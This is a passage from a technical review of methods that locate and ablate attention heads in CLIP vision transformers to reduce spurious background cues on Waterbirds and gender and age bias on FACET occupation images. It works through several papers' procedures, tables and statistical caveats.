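Yeo and colleagues object that two people could mark different heads, even with full documentation, and that the work grows with the number of heads. The published labels leave room for such disagreement. A strict annotator might require all five top labels to describe places or scenes, which would select L21H11, L22H13 and L22H2. L21H13 has four such labels, including a farmhouse and a fishing port, but its fifth is a motorsport race, and L21H14 has only three. L23H5 has flowing water, a meadow and tree branches, which seem to describe exactly what separates the Waterbirds backgrounds, but someone looking for "locations" could reasonably classify it as a plant head.

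The labels also depend on the pool of candidate sentences. If no sentence mentions what a head responds to, the head will get the nearest available description or a jumble of descriptions. Gandelsman and colleagues tried a second pool of 28,767 sentences, written for the individual ImageNet classes. It gave higher accuracy when each head had only a few descriptions, so the general pool must have lacked good descriptions for at least some heads. With 60 descriptions per head the two pools did about equally well, but a person annotating heads reads only the top few. The same problem would affect a search for gender heads if the pool held few sentences about people.

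The labels also depend on the choice of images, because they describe how a head's output varies across ImageNet. More than a hundred of ImageNet's thousand classes are dog breeds, and "An image with dogs" is among the top five labels of at least six of the 64 late heads. On images of birds in front of lakes and bamboo, the output of those heads may vary mainly in other ways. L22H13's output evidently differs between images of Thailand and the Netherlands, but this does not show that it also differs between lakes and forests, which is the distinction that matters on Waterbirds.

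Even an accurate label doesn't show how much a head affects the decision. That depends on the dot product of the head's contribution with t_land − t_water, the difference between the two class embeddings. In an invented example, one head's contribution changes by 0.10 between two images, in a direction whose cosine with the class difference is 0.05. This changes the numerator of the landbird lead by 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005 times the length of the class difference. A second head's contribution changes by only 0.03, but in a direction with a cosine of 0.6, so its effect is 0.018 times that length, more than three times as large. TextSpan bases its labels on variation within each head and doesn't use the classes, so it may give the first head a clear place label and the second a vague one.

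Yeo and colleagues found a likely example in ViT-L-14. They found that L22H2 was the head that best identifies the background itself. Its labels are kinds of scene, so an annotator would have found it. But the head that their procedure identifies as causing wrong answers on Waterbirds is L23H14, which they believe links the background to the type of bird. Its top labels are dogs, soaring birds, swimming fish, bikes and boats. Someone looking for places would probably leave it alone, and someone trying to protect bird recognition might deliberately keep it.

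The annotators may have missed an important head, but the heads they chose by label improved worst-group accuracy more than ablating L23H14 alone. Ablating only L23H14 raised worst-group accuracy on ViT-L-14 to 51.8%, ten points less than the label-based edit in the same paper.

### Replacing the annotator with a score

Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, repeated the edit on six vision transformers and chose the components by a numerical score. They argue that heads and features often don't match one to one, since a component may encode several features or only part of one. It then makes more sense to rank all components by how strongly they express a feature than to assign each head a single role.

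To score a component for "location", they used the space spanned by the text vectors of seven words (sea, beach, forest, desert, city, sky and marsh). They projected both the component's contribution and the whole embedding into this space and measured how closely the two correlate across ImageNet images. For the Waterbirds edit, they selected the ten components that scored high for location but not for the class "bird", and replaced each with its average over Waterbirds. Their components include MLP blocks as well as attention heads.

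Five of the six models have no text encoder, so for these Balasubramanian and colleagues trained linear maps from each component's contribution to CLIP's embedding space. The maps are imprecise. For DeiT, a transformer trained on ImageNet labels, the researchers could also derive component labels directly from the model's class vectors, and only 18.5% of those labels reappeared after the mapping.

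They also rebuilt Waterbirds without the background photographs that already contained birds, so their results are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. Accuracies are percentages, given before and after the edit.

| Model | Worst group | Waterbird on water | Landbird on land |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B-16 | 50.7 → 74.4 | 92.0 → 81.4 | 94.8 → 85.7 |
| DeiT | 73.3 → 81.5 | 98.5 → 97.1 | 99.1 → 98.0 |
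| DINO | 80.0 → 91.1 | 98.5 → 94.4 | 98.2 → 95.6 |
| DINOv2 | 96.7 → 97.8 | 99.4 → 98.9 | 100.0 → 99.7 |
| Swin | 83.4 → 87.1 | 98.9 → 98.9 | 99.4 → 99.4 |
| MaxViT | 77.7 → 81.4 | 95.9 → 94.2 | 97.0 → 96.1 |

Worst-group accuracy rises on every model, which is good evidence that the effect isn't limited to CLIP or to one annotator's judgement. However, Balasubramanian and colleagues don't compare the chosen components with random ones, and the score still depends on ImageNet and on a few words they say they chose arbitrarily.

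CLIP shows both the largest gain and the largest loss. The difference between backgrounds shrinks from 41.3 to 6.8 points for waterbirds and from 41.4 to 11.3 for landbirds. The hand-annotated edit did not remove the difference this thoroughly on any model. But both matched groups lose about ten points, and the accuracies alone can't separate the expected loss of a helpful cue from damage to bird recognition. These group accuracies imply that the edit would lower CLIP's average from about 92% to 84% on a dataset with the same mix of groups as the Waterbirds training set. The same calculation for Gandelsman and colleagues' edit of ViT-L-14 gives a small rise, from about 92% to 93%.

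## Choosing heads from the model's own mistakes

Text labels describe what a head responds to, but they don't show whether the head causes wrong answers. Locate-Then-Correct (LTC), a method Yeo and colleagues published in 2025, starts from the wrong answers. It looks for heads that strongly favour the model's answer when an unusual background has led the model to misidentify a bird, and that do so less often when the model gets such images right. It mean-ablates these heads, then strengthens others that help to recognise the bird.

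### Locating the heads

LTC uses only the mismatched groups, which on Waterbirds are landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. In these images the bird and the background suggest opposite answers, so the background is a likely cause of any mistake. Most of CLIP's errors are in these groups. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) reports that a ViT-B-32 model has 34.6% accuracy for landbirds on water and 59.0% for waterbirds on land, compared with 88.5% and 94.4% for the same classes on matching backgrounds. Given the test set's group sizes, the mismatched half of the images accounts for about 85% of that model's errors.

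The procedure has five steps:

1. Classify the mismatched images with the unedited model, and separate the wrong answers from the right ones.
2. For each image, calculate how far each head favours the model's answer over the other class. This is c(l, h) · (t_answer − t_other), the head's contribution to the lead of the chosen class.
3. Give the head with the highest value a score of 1 for that image, and every other head a score of 0.
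4. Average the scores over the wrong images, and separately over the right images. Each head now has two shares, and the shares in each set add up to 1.
5. Subtract each head's right-image share from its wrong-image share. If the difference is above a threshold, the head is spurious. If the opposite difference is above the threshold, the head is class-relevant.

The threshold is 1 divided by the number of heads that ranked first on at least one image. If there are more than two classes, step 2 uses the second most probable class as the other class.

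Here is an invented model with four heads, all of which come top at least once, so the threshold is 1/4 = 0.25.

| Head | Share of wrong images | Share of right images | Wrong minus right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | −0.40 | Class-relevant |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.15 | +0.45 | Spurious |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.25 | −0.05 | Neither |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 | Neither |

Head 2 ranks first in 60% of the mistakes but only 15% of the right answers, so LTC would ablate it. Head 1 shows the opposite pattern, so LTC would strengthen it. Head 3 matters about equally in both sets, but with a threshold of zero, LTC would count it as class-relevant because of a difference of five images in a hundred, which could easily be chance.

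Step 3 makes the result easy to read but discards a lot of information. If one head contributes 0.041 to the wrong answer on every misclassified image and another contributes 0.040, the first gets a share of 1 and the second gets 0, even though removing either would help about equally. LTC can also miss a group of heads that together carry a great deal of the background but only a little each.

Another way to choose heads is to ablate each one in turn and measure the outcome, as *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* did for image search. This would take little compute on Waterbirds if the head contributions were stored. Yeo and colleagues don't compare LTC with this method, so it's unclear how much their scoring rule improves on it.

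### Predicted class or true class?

The preprint describes step 2 in two ways. One passage describes scoring the heads for the class the model predicts, and a later passage describes scoring them for the true class. These are the same class when the model is right, but when it is wrong the two methods give opposite scores.

In the invented example of a landbird on water, the species head contributes +0.030 to the landbird lead, the background head −0.045 and everything else +0.005, so the model wrongly answers "waterbird". The background head comes top, with +0.045, if we score the heads for the predicted class. Scoring them for the true class would instead put the species head top, with +0.030, and LTC would treat the head that supported the right answer as possibly spurious. A head that responds to the background would also rarely come top on any mismatched image under this scoring, so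 the subtraction could not find it.

The preprint's derivation divides the scores by their total, which may reconcile the two versions. For this image the total for the true class is −0.010, and dividing by a negative number reverses the signs, so the species head gets −3, the background head +4.5 and the rest −0.5. If the division comes before the choice of the top head, both versions select the background head. But in the formulas the choice comes first, and in that order only the version that uses the predicted class selects the background head. LTC therefore almost certainly uses the predicted class, or something equivalent to it.

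### Knowledge injection

LTC's second step, knowledge injection, strengthens the class-relevant heads. Yeo and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to list visual differences between waterbirds and landbirds as pairs of short phrases. CLIP's text encoder turns both phrases of a pair into vectors. Subtracting one vector from the other and scaling the result to length 1 gives a direction u, and each class-relevant head's contribution c then becomes

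c + (c · u) u

This doubles the part of c that lies along u and leaves the rest unchanged. If c is (0.03, 0.04) and u is (1, 0), the new contribution is (0.06, 0.04). LTC repeats the step for every pair of phrases, so the effects of overlapping directions compound. Two identical directions would multiply the component along them by four.

The quality of the phrases matters. The preprint's example of a pair is "water background" and "land background", which is the spurious cue itself. The example may just be badly chosen, since the prompt specified "true visual differences". But if the directions included such a pair, injection would amplify any background information that the class-relevant heads still carry.

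Injection doesn't use the correct label either. It strengthens a head's existing contribution toward a class, whether or not that class is correct. The table continues the invented example and assumes that u points exactly along the difference between the two classes. It shows the "landbird" score minus the "waterbird" score. The waterbird on water is the hard picture from before, which the model classifies correctly only because of the water.

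| Image | Unedited | Ablation alone | Injection alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on water | −0.010, wrong | +0.030, right | +0.020, right | +0.060, right |
| Waterbird on land | +0.030, wrong | −0.010, right | +0.020, wrong | −0.020, right |
| Waterbird on water | −0.030, right | +0.010, wrong | −0.020, right | +0.020, wrong |

Injection alone corrects the landbird by making the evidence from its plumage and shape outweigh the water. The background head still shifts the lead by as much as before, so the model remains just as sensitive to the background. Ablation removes that sensitivity and also corrects the waterbird on land, but it takes away the cue the model relied on for the hard picture.

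### What each step contributes on Waterbirds

Yeo and colleagues tested the two steps separately and together. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, with average accuracy in brackets. For the separate steps, the average is the worst-group accuracy plus the gap the preprint reports. The last row repeats their measurement of the edit based on text labels.

| Edit | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-14 | ViT-H-14 |
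|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7 (72.1) | 44.5 (72.3) | 50.3 (69.5) |
| Ablation alone | 62.5 (75.6) | 51.8 (75.0) | 60.5 (72.1) |
| Injection alone | 67.3 (73.9) | 72.9 (83.0) | 69.7 (75.0) |
| Both | 73.3 (74.6) | 74.6 (84.1) | 71.3 (74.9) |
| Heads chosen by text label, ablation only | 62.3 (76.7) | 61.8 (78.5) | 58.7 (71.5) |

Most of LTC's gain comes from injection. Injection alone raises worst-group accuracy by 18 to 28 points, and ablation alone raises it by 7 to 13. These gains overlap because both steps can correct the same image, so each step adds less when it is applied second. Injection still adds more than ablation when each is applied second, with 10.8 points against 6.0 on ViT-B-16, 22.8 against 1.7 on ViT-L-14, and 10.8 against 1.6 on ViT-H-14.

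The small gains from ablation on the two larger models may be noise. Yeo and colleagues repeated the full method with three sets of phrases, and the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy was 2.9 points on ViT-L-14 and 5.5 on ViT-H-14. On ViT-H-14 the mean over the three sets was 66.7%, lower than the 69.7% for injection alone in the table. On ViT-B-16 the standard deviation was only 0.5, so the six points that ablation adds there are more convincing.

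The figures in the "Both" row are therefore not evidence that deleting heads repairs CLIP. If LTC and the label-based edit are limited to removing heads, they do about equally well on ViT-B-16 and ViT-H-14, and the label-based edit is ten points better on ViT-L-14. The full LTC method's advantage comes from injection, a step the label-based edit doesn't have. A fairer test would apply injection to the heads whose labels mention birds.

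The choice of heads still matters, because applying both steps to random heads lowered worst-group accuracy on all three models.

LTC may also make the smallest model, ViT-B-16, less accurate on landbirds on land. Yeo and colleagues report that with both steps, this model scores 73.3% on its worst group and 74.6% on average. Landbirds on land make up 39% of the test images, and no group scores below 73.3%, so their accuracy can be at most 73.3 + 1.3/0.39, or about 76.6%. (If the average gives all four groups equal weight, the limit is 78.5%.) Gandelsman and colleagues measured 96.1% for this group on the unedited model. The two papers start from somewhat different accuracies, but LTC probably narrowed the gap partly by making the model worse at this group, although Yeo and colleagues write that it avoids such a trade-off. For the two larger models, they report improvements on both matched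 and mismatched images.

### The claim of a 50% gain

The abstracts of the preprint and the 2026 conference version, *Locate then Correct*, both claim a gain of more than 50% in worst-group accuracy over other methods that need no training. Neither specifies whether this means percentage points or a relative gain. One comparison on Waterbirds is consistent with percentage points. On ViT-H-14, LTC scores 71.3% on the worst group, 53.2 points above a rival method that edits the text embeddings and scores 18.1%. But that rival did far worse than the unedited model, which scored 50.3%. The table below gives LTC's relative gains, calculated from the preprint's accuracies.

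| Compared with | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-14 | ViT-H-14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 47% | 68% | 42% |
| Heads chosen by text label | 18% | 21% | 21% |
| Best other method without training | 8% | 2% | 17% |

The relative gain exceeds 50% over the unedited ViT-L-14, which is a baseline, and over the method that edits the text embeddings on ViT-H-14. Over the best alternative on each model, the gain is between 2% and 17%. The abstract's figure is therefore true of some comparisons but represents the overall results poorly.

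### Heads that tie the background to the bird

The head that causes mistakes about birds is not necessarily the one that best identifies the background. Yeo and colleagues had CLIP classify the background instead of the bird, and looked for the head that most often ranked first when CLIP was right. On all three models, this head was different from the one that caused the bird mistakes. The table shows the leading head of each kind, with some of its TextSpan labels.

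| Model | Behind mistakes about birds | Best for the background | Most class-relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | L10H10: "Tranquil boating on a lake", "Serene garden pond" | L11H6: "Photo taken in Namib Desert", "contemplative coastal view" | L11H5: "Image with a seagull", "Photo of a reptile" |
| ViT-L-14 | L23H14: "An image with dogs", "Majestic soaring birds" | L22H2: "Urban park greenery", "cozy home interior" | L23H2: "Image showing prairie grouse", "Image with a penguin" |
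| ViT-H-14 | L30H11: "calming riverbank scene", "Sandy beach shores" | L28H11: "A bamboo", "A picture of a baby" | L31H2: "detailed reptile close-up", "A spiky texture" |

They then ablated the two kinds of heads and measured how well CLIP could still name the background. Ablating the heads that were best for the background reduced this accuracy much more steeply than ablating the heads behind the bird mistakes. Ablating the heads behind the bird mistakes also did little damage in a harder task, where CLIP had to identify the bird and the background together from prompts such as "A photo of a landbird on ocean". Yeo and colleagues conclude that the heads behind the bird mistakes are association heads, which tie the background to the class, while other heads carry the information about the background and the bird themselves.

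This is possible because CLIP's image embedding is a sum that includes a separate contribution from each head. One head can distinguish lakes from forests while hardly affecting the choice between "landbird" and "waterbird". Another can respond to water by pushing the embedding towards "waterbird". Removing only the second head weakens the link between scenery and species but leaves CLIP able to find "a bird on a lake", so it is a more targeted edit than removing every head that describes places.

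However, redundancy could produce the same results. If several other heads carry the same information as an association head, ablating that head will do little damage to the joint task, even if it encodes both the background and the bird. The experiment therefore shows that the model can do the joint task without these heads, but not what they encode.

Yeo and colleagues also tried to identify what the heads represent by finding the caption words that best matched the heads' contributions. They used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each word of a text adds to a score. For the association heads of ViT-L-14, seven of the top ten words concern birds, including "beak", "warbler" and "gull", and the other three, "bamboo", "lake" and "forest", describe scenery. On ViT-B-16, three words concern birds and seven describe scenery. On ViT-H-14, all ten describe scenery, so the heads there could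 be representing only the background.

LTC finds L23H14 because it so often ranks first when ViT-L-14 makes a mistake. Someone choosing heads by their labels would probably keep it. The background must also affect the decision in other ways, since removing L23H14 alone improves results on the worst group less than half as much as removing the location heads does. Yeo and colleagues don't report the effect of removing L23H14 and the location heads together.

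*When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP* (Zawish and Davy, 2026) offers only weak evidence for the same link between scenery and class names. Zawish and Davy compared the patches of Waterbirds images with a general prompt such as "a photo of a bird", using the same kind of OpenCLIP ViT-L-14 model. In all four groups, the background patches matched the prompt better than the bird patches did. They attribute this to training on captions, which aligns a background that regularly accompanies a class with the class's name. But their procedure splits each image into segments without using labels and treats the segment that matches the prompt *less* well as the bird, so the result follows largely from the definition. One would need to repeat the comparison with the birds' true outlines, which Waterbirds has because its makers cut the birds out.

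Yeo and colleagues found that the heads behind the mistakes about occupations were the same ones that identified gender, so gender had no separate association heads. They suggest this is because a background fills more of the picture than the signs of a person's gender do, but they don't test this explanation.

### The labels that LTC needs

LTC changes no weights, but it needs labelled images. The user must know each bird's true class to tell right answers from wrong ones, and its background to pick out the mismatched groups. The label-based edit needs neither, only a person to read the heads' descriptions.

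Yeo and colleagues used 4,795 Waterbirds images to locate the heads, and in 240 of them the bird and background are mismatched. They call this the validation set, but it has the same size and the same share of mismatched images (5%) as the standard training set. If it is the same set, 184 of the 240 mismatched images show landbirds on water and only 56 show waterbirds on land, so the chosen heads mainly reflect mistakes of one kind.

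On ViT-L-14, LTC found its best heads with only about 20% of the labels, or some 48 mismatched images. ViT-H-14 needed more, and ViT-B-16 did best with most of the labels. In the larger models, a single head of each kind has a share of nearly 60%, which is easy to detect. In ViT-B-16, the class-relevant head L11H5 ranks first fairly often on both wrong and right images, so the subtraction leaves a smaller difference, which makes small samples risky. The difference between two shares near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.14 with 24 wrong and 24 right images, and about 0.06 with 120 of each.

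Locating the heads on all images instead of only the mismatched ones avoids the need for background labels, but it can greatly reduce worst-group accuracy. On ViT-B-16, worst-group accuracy after both steps was 15%, compared with 73.3% when the heads were located on mismatched images and 49.7% for the unedited model. On ViT-H-14, using all images lowered it only from 71.3% to 69.3%, and on ViT-L-14 the procedure selected the same heads either way.

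The mix of images probably explains what happened. If the unedited ViT-B-16 has the group accuracies that Gandelsman and colleagues measured, it gets about 380 of the 4,795 images wrong, and roughly three quarters of these mistakes are on *matching* backgrounds, where the scenery favours the right answer. About 97% of its right answers are also on matching backgrounds. A head that ties water to waterbirds will then often rank first when the model is right, and the subtraction can misclassify it as class-relevant. Yeo and colleagues confirm that LTC mixed up spurious and class-relevant heads on this model. Knowledge injection then strengthened the association that LTC was supposed to remove.

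Yeo and colleagues also had CLIP predict each image's background without additional training, and used the predictions in place of true background labels to form the groups. This requires knowing in advance which cue to ask about, and it still requires the true class of each bird to identify CLIP's mistakes. With predicted backgrounds, worst-group accuracy was 75.5% on ViT-L-14 and 73.7% on ViT-H-14, slightly higher than with the true background labels. On ViT-B-16 it was 61.8%, compared with 73.3% with the true labels and 62.3% for the edit that uses text labels and no labelled birds.

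## Finding heads that carry gender or age

LTC needs labelled mistakes, and the label-based edit needs an annotator. Because a few words can name gender and age, one can search for them more directly by comparing each head's output with texts such as "female person" or "elderly". Yasser and colleagues based their 2026 audit of the OpenCLIP ViT-L-14 on this comparison, using the FACET photographs. They first dropped ten occupations that they describe as prediction sinks, including "patient", "student" and "speaker". This left 42 occupations and 25,416 images, of which the unedited model classified 64.30% correctly.

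### Comparing heads with text prototypes

A text prototype is the average of CLIP's embeddings for five near-synonyms. The "doctor" prototype averages "Doctor", "Physician", "Medical professional", "Healthcare provider" and "MD", and the "female" prototype averages "Female person", "Woman", "Feminine face", "Female individual" and "She". There are 42 occupation prototypes and six demographic ones: male, female and non-binary for gender, and young, middle and older for age.

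For each head and each occupation, Yasser and colleagues averaged the head's contributions over all images of that occupation. They then took the cosine similarity of this average with the occupation's prototype and with each demographic prototype. A head becomes a candidate if it passes two thresholds for at least one occupation:

1. The gap threshold compares the two largest similarities to demographic prototypes, ignoring their signs. The largest must exceed the second largest by a set amount, which excludes heads that respond to people in general.
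2. The occupation threshold requires a minimum similarity to the occupation's prototype, again ignoring the sign. This excludes heads that have little to do with the job.

Here are four invented heads, scored on images of nurses with a gap threshold of 0.03 and an occupation threshold of 0.05.

| Head | Female | Male | Non-binary | Nurse | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.10 | Candidate |
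| B | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.10 | Rejected, gap only 0.01 |
| C | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 | Rejected, too little to do with nurses |
| D | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.01 | 0.08 | Rejected, gap is 0 |

Head D points towards "female" and equally far away from "male", so it looks like a very good gender head, but the rule ignores signs, so it rejects the head. Exact cancellation is probably rare in CLIP, since the texts for "man" and "woman" have a lot in common. Still, the rule favours heads that point towards one value over heads that contrast two values.

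The averaging is a bigger problem because it can hide a head that responds to gender. Suppose a head pushes the embedding towards "female" for every woman and equally far in the opposite direction for every man. The audit covers 179 female and 180 male doctors, so the two effects nearly cancel and the head looks neutral on doctors. The procedure could still find this head through an occupation in which one gender is much more common. The average also includes the constant part of the head's output, which mean ablation leaves in place, so a head can pass both thresholds even if ablating it would change nothing. Passing the thresholds is therefore weak evidence that a head causes bias, and the main evidence has to come from the ablation.

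As a check, Yasser and colleagues also ran TextSpan on the FACET images. They added the 42 occupation texts and six demographic texts to a general pool of 3,497 descriptions, then looked at the top 20 labels for each head. A demographic text can reach the top 20 only if it explains more of the head's variation than thousands of other descriptions. This check uses differences between images, so it avoids the averaging problem.

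### Cramér's V

Yasser and colleagues measured bias with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1 and describes how strongly the model's predictions depend on demographic group. The table below shows the unedited model's predictions for doctors, with counts calculated from the percentages and group sizes in the audit.

| | Predicted doctor | Predicted nurse | Predicted something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
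| Male doctors | 67 | 71 | 42 | 180 |
| Female doctors | 24 | 140 | 15 | 179 |
| Total | 91 | 211 | 57 | 359 |

If gender made no difference, both rows would have about the same proportions. The expected count for men predicted as doctors would be 180 × 91 / 359 = 45.6, but the actual count is 67. The chi-squared statistic adds up these discrepancies over all the cells:

χ² = sum of (observed − expected)² / expected = 55.7

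V = √(χ² / (N × (m − 1)))

where N is the number of images and m is the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller. Here N is 359 and m is 2, so V = √(55.7/359) = 0.39. The audit reports 0.399, because it counts each predicted occupation separately instead of merging the less common ones.

V doesn't depend on which predictions are correct. Swapping the "doctor" and "nurse" columns, or the two rows, would leave it unchanged. V also tends to be above zero even when there is no real dependence. In that case, χ² averages about (rows − 1) × (columns − 1), so if the predictions for 359 doctors fall into ten occupations, V would typically be near √(9/359) = 0.16.

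### Bias before the edit

Yasser and colleagues ran a chi-squared test for each occupation, corrected for the number of tests, and required at least 20 images per demographic group. They found significant gender disparities in 19 of the 42 occupations and significant age disparities in seven. The disparities go beyond doctors and nurses. For example, the model recognised 82.4% of the male ballplayers but 33.3% of the female ones, and it misclassified 30.0% of the women as tennis players.

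The largest age disparity is among guards. The model recognised 89.3% of the young guards and 44.8% of the older ones. It also classed 28.6% of the older nurses as doctors, against 4.3% of the young ones. Few age disparities are significant, perhaps partly because the images show few older people. There are 29 older guards, for example, and a test on so few images can detect only large differences.

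These are real photographs, so the men and women in them may differ in more than gender. Female ballplayers might play a different sport from male ones, wear different clothes or appear on different pitches. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025) argues that such spurious features can distort evaluations of gender bias. A high V shows that predictions differ between pictures of men and women, but some of that difference may come from such features rather than from how the model treats gender.

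### Removing four heads

The search selected four gender heads: L21H2, L21H10, L22H14 and L23H4. Mean-ablating all four lowered the global V by about 5%, from 0.381 to 0.362, and raised accuracy from 64.30% to 64.72%, or about 107 more correctly classified images. Removing random heads from the same layers did not lower V in this way.

The global V of 0.381 can't be the average of the values for the separate occupations. The five highest run from 0.450 down to 0.255, so the average over the 19 significantly biased occupations is at most 0.28. The global V more likely comes from one table that pools all the occupations. A pooled V also reflects real differences in who does which job. In a collection with 100 nurses, 80 of them women, and 100 soldiers, 80 of them men, a perfect classifier would have a V of 0 within each occupation but 0.6 in the pooled table. If the global V is pooled, no fair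 edit could bring it to zero, and the 5% understates how much of the removable bias is gone.

The results for single occupations are easier to interpret. This table shows the predictions for doctors, in per cent, when each head is ablated alone and when all four are ablated together.

| Ablated | V | Men classed as doctors | Men classed as nurses | Women classed as doctors | Women classed as nurses |
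|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.399 | 37.2 | 39.4 | 13.4 | 78.2 |
| L23H4 | 0.237 | 38.3 | 37.8 | 26.3 | 60.9 |
| L21H2 | 0.355 | 36.7 | 39.4 | 14.0 | 74.3 |
| L21H10 | 0.356 | 37.8 | 38.9 | 16.2 | 73.7 |
| L22H14 | 0.402 | 36.7 | 39.4 | 13.4 | 78.8 |
| All four | 0.212 | 38.3 | 36.7 | 29.6 | 55.3 |

Ablating L23H4, in the last layer, lowers V by 0.162, which is 87% of the reduction from ablating all four heads, and nearly doubles the share of female doctors that the model recognises. Ablating either of the two heads in layer 21 alone lowers V by about 0.04, but ablating the other three heads along with L23H4 lowers V by only a further 0.025, so the heads' effects overlap. Ablating L22H14 has no useful effect here, and the head may be a false positive.

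With all four heads removed, the model labels 41 fewer female doctors as nurses. It correctly labels 29 more as doctors and gives 12 more some other wrong occupation. Most of the change is therefore a real improvement, but women are still 18.6 points more likely than men to be mistaken for nurses.

An annotator reading the labels that Gandelsman and colleagues published in 2023 would have found the most important head for gender. In the last four layers of this model, only L21H2 and L23H4 have both "A photo of a woman" and "A photo of a man" among their top five labels. The labels of L22H14 are about colour and light. Reading the labels would have worked well for gender, even though they came from ImageNet pictures, but not for the bird mistakes that Yeo and colleagues traced to L23H14.

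### Gains for doctors, losses for nurses

Accuracy rose in 11 of the 19 occupations with significant gender disparities, fell in seven and stayed the same in one. Average accuracy across the 19 rose from 58.1% to 58.7%. It rose 7.6 points for doctors and 5.7 for soldiers, and fell 5.4 for nurses, the largest drop.

Yasser and colleagues expected this trade-off. If the model treats female gender as evidence for "nurse", removing that cue helps it recognise female doctors but makes it worse at recognising female nurses, just as removing the water cue makes it worse at recognising some waterbirds on water. Nurses had the highest V of any occupation, but the paper doesn't break down the nurse results by gender after the ablation. A loss among female nurses would fit the explanation, but a loss among male nurses would be a new harm, because the unedited model already recognised them far less often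 than female nurses.

The edit may also favour "doctor" over "nurse" regardless of gender. If L23H4 carried only gender, replacing its output with an average should slightly weaken the male signal in images of male doctors and push some of them towards "nurse". Instead, the share of male doctors classed as nurses fell slightly, from 39.4% to 37.8%. That difference is only three images, so it could be chance. But we would also expect a fall if the average shifted the boundary between the two jobs in favour of "doctor", which would reduce accuracy on nurses of both genders.

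Craftsmen show why a smaller accuracy gap doesn't necessarily mean that gender has stopped mattering.

| | Unedited | Four heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Men classed as craftsmen | 41.5% | 38.6% |
| Women classed as craftsmen | 31.6% | 41.1% |
| Men classed as sellers | 14.2% | 15.2% |
| Women classed as sellers | 38.6% | 31.0% |
| V | 0.279 | 0.220 |

Before the edit, the model recognised men 9.9 points more often than women. Afterwards it recognised women 2.5 points more often than men, which is well within the sampling error for 158 women. The bias in accuracy has gone, but the model still mistakes women for sellers twice as often as it mistakes men for sellers, so V falls by only about a fifth. L23H4 again accounts for 0.053 of the 0.059 change.

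One late head has a surprisingly large effect on several decisions, but roughly half of the V for doctors and four fifths of the V for craftsmen remain after removing all four heads. This supports a weaker claim than the one Yasser and colleagues suggest, that gender reaches the prediction through a narrow bottleneck just before the output. Part of the remaining V is due to chance, and part could come from differences between the photographs or from gender information in other heads or the MLP blocks.

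### Age

The same procedure selected three heads for age: L21H5, L22H4 and L23H4. Ablating them lowered the global V for age only slightly, from 0.224 to 0.222, and raised accuracy by 0.20 points. Among guards, V rose from 0.238 to 0.247, and the model still recognised 44.8% of older guards.

Yasser and colleagues infer that age may be spread over more heads than gender, but they accept that their ranking might be bad at finding age heads. The gap threshold gives some reason to suspect the ranking. Ages form a scale, so a head that responds to older people will often respond to middle-aged people too, and no single prototype will stand out. The prototypes are also loosely separated, since "adult" belongs to the middle group but describes almost everyone at work.

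The guard results add little to the argument either way because they include only 29 images of older guards. Ablating L23H4 alone lowered accuracy for older guards from 44.8% to 41.4%, a difference of one image. A better test would combine several occupations with enough older people in each.

L23H4 appears in both lists, which complicates the contrast between gender and age. Ablating the three age heads lowered the global V for gender by 0.015, nearly as much as the 0.019 from ablating the four gender heads. Yasser and colleagues attribute most of this to L23H4. The head encodes more than gender, since its 2023 labels also include "A photo of a young person" and "Image with three people", but its effect is much larger for gender than for age. The audit mainly found one influential head that responds to people, plus several others that each contribute little.

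### Tuning on the measure of success

Yasser and colleagues chose the two thresholds by a grid search over 40 values of one and 60 of the other, or 2,400 pairs. For each pair, they ablated every head that passed and measured the result on FACET. They kept the pair that gave the lowest average V over the significantly biased occupations without lowering accuracy. They then reported V and accuracy on the same images. They acknowledge that this risks circularity and give three replies.

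First, they argue that the search selects thresholds, not heads, because the alignment scores don't depend on the ablation. This is only partly convincing, because each pair of thresholds produces a set of heads, so choosing the best pair also means choosing the best of the sets the alignment scores allow.

Their second reply, the comparison with random heads, rules out the idea that removing any late heads would work. But the comparison somewhat favours the selected heads, because the random sets were not chosen by a search for the best result.

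Third, they point to the TextSpan labels and to how predictions change within each occupation. The labels are good evidence because TextSpan doesn't use V. The changes in predictions are weaker evidence because the search minimised V for a set of occupations that included doctors and craftsmen.

Tuning alone is unlikely to explain a drop as large as the one for doctors, but it could explain the small rise in overall accuracy, because the search rejected every setting that lowered accuracy. Choosing the thresholds on half of the images and measuring on the other half would show whether tuning explains either result, without requiring new data.

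The audit does not show how the edit affects non-binary people. FACET has only 55 images of them in these 42 occupations, and no more than ten in any one, so Yasser and colleagues left them out of the significance tests. They still used the non-binary prototype to select heads, so a head could qualify because of that prototype even though nobody could check the edit's effect on non-binary people.

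The audit also covers only the last four layers of a single model. *Data Matters Most*, which compares OpenAI's CLIP models with OpenCLIP, found that a larger encoder reduces gender skew in the OpenAI models but increases it in OpenCLIP. Since model size affects even the amount of bias so differently in the two families, there is little reason to assume that other models concentrate bias in one late head.

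### Diagnosis or repair?

Yasser and colleagues treat mean ablation only as a causal test. If removing a head changes predictions in the direction that its gender ranking suggests, the head carries gender information that the classifier uses. They do not call this debiasing because ablation removes everything a head contributes, including whatever is useful, and because neutralising a head that favours one demographic value can bias predictions towards another value of the same attribute.

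The results support the first reason better than the second. Accuracy fell for nurses when it rose for doctors, which is a shift between occupations. The accuracy on craftsmen comes closest to a reversal between genders, but the new gap is too small to count. The second reason is plausible in principle. Mean ablation replaces the head's output for each person with the average output, which will resemble the output for a man if most people in the collection are men. The classifier would then treat women more like men, and its treatment of men would hardly change. Whether this is fair depends on the occupation and on what the classifier is for.

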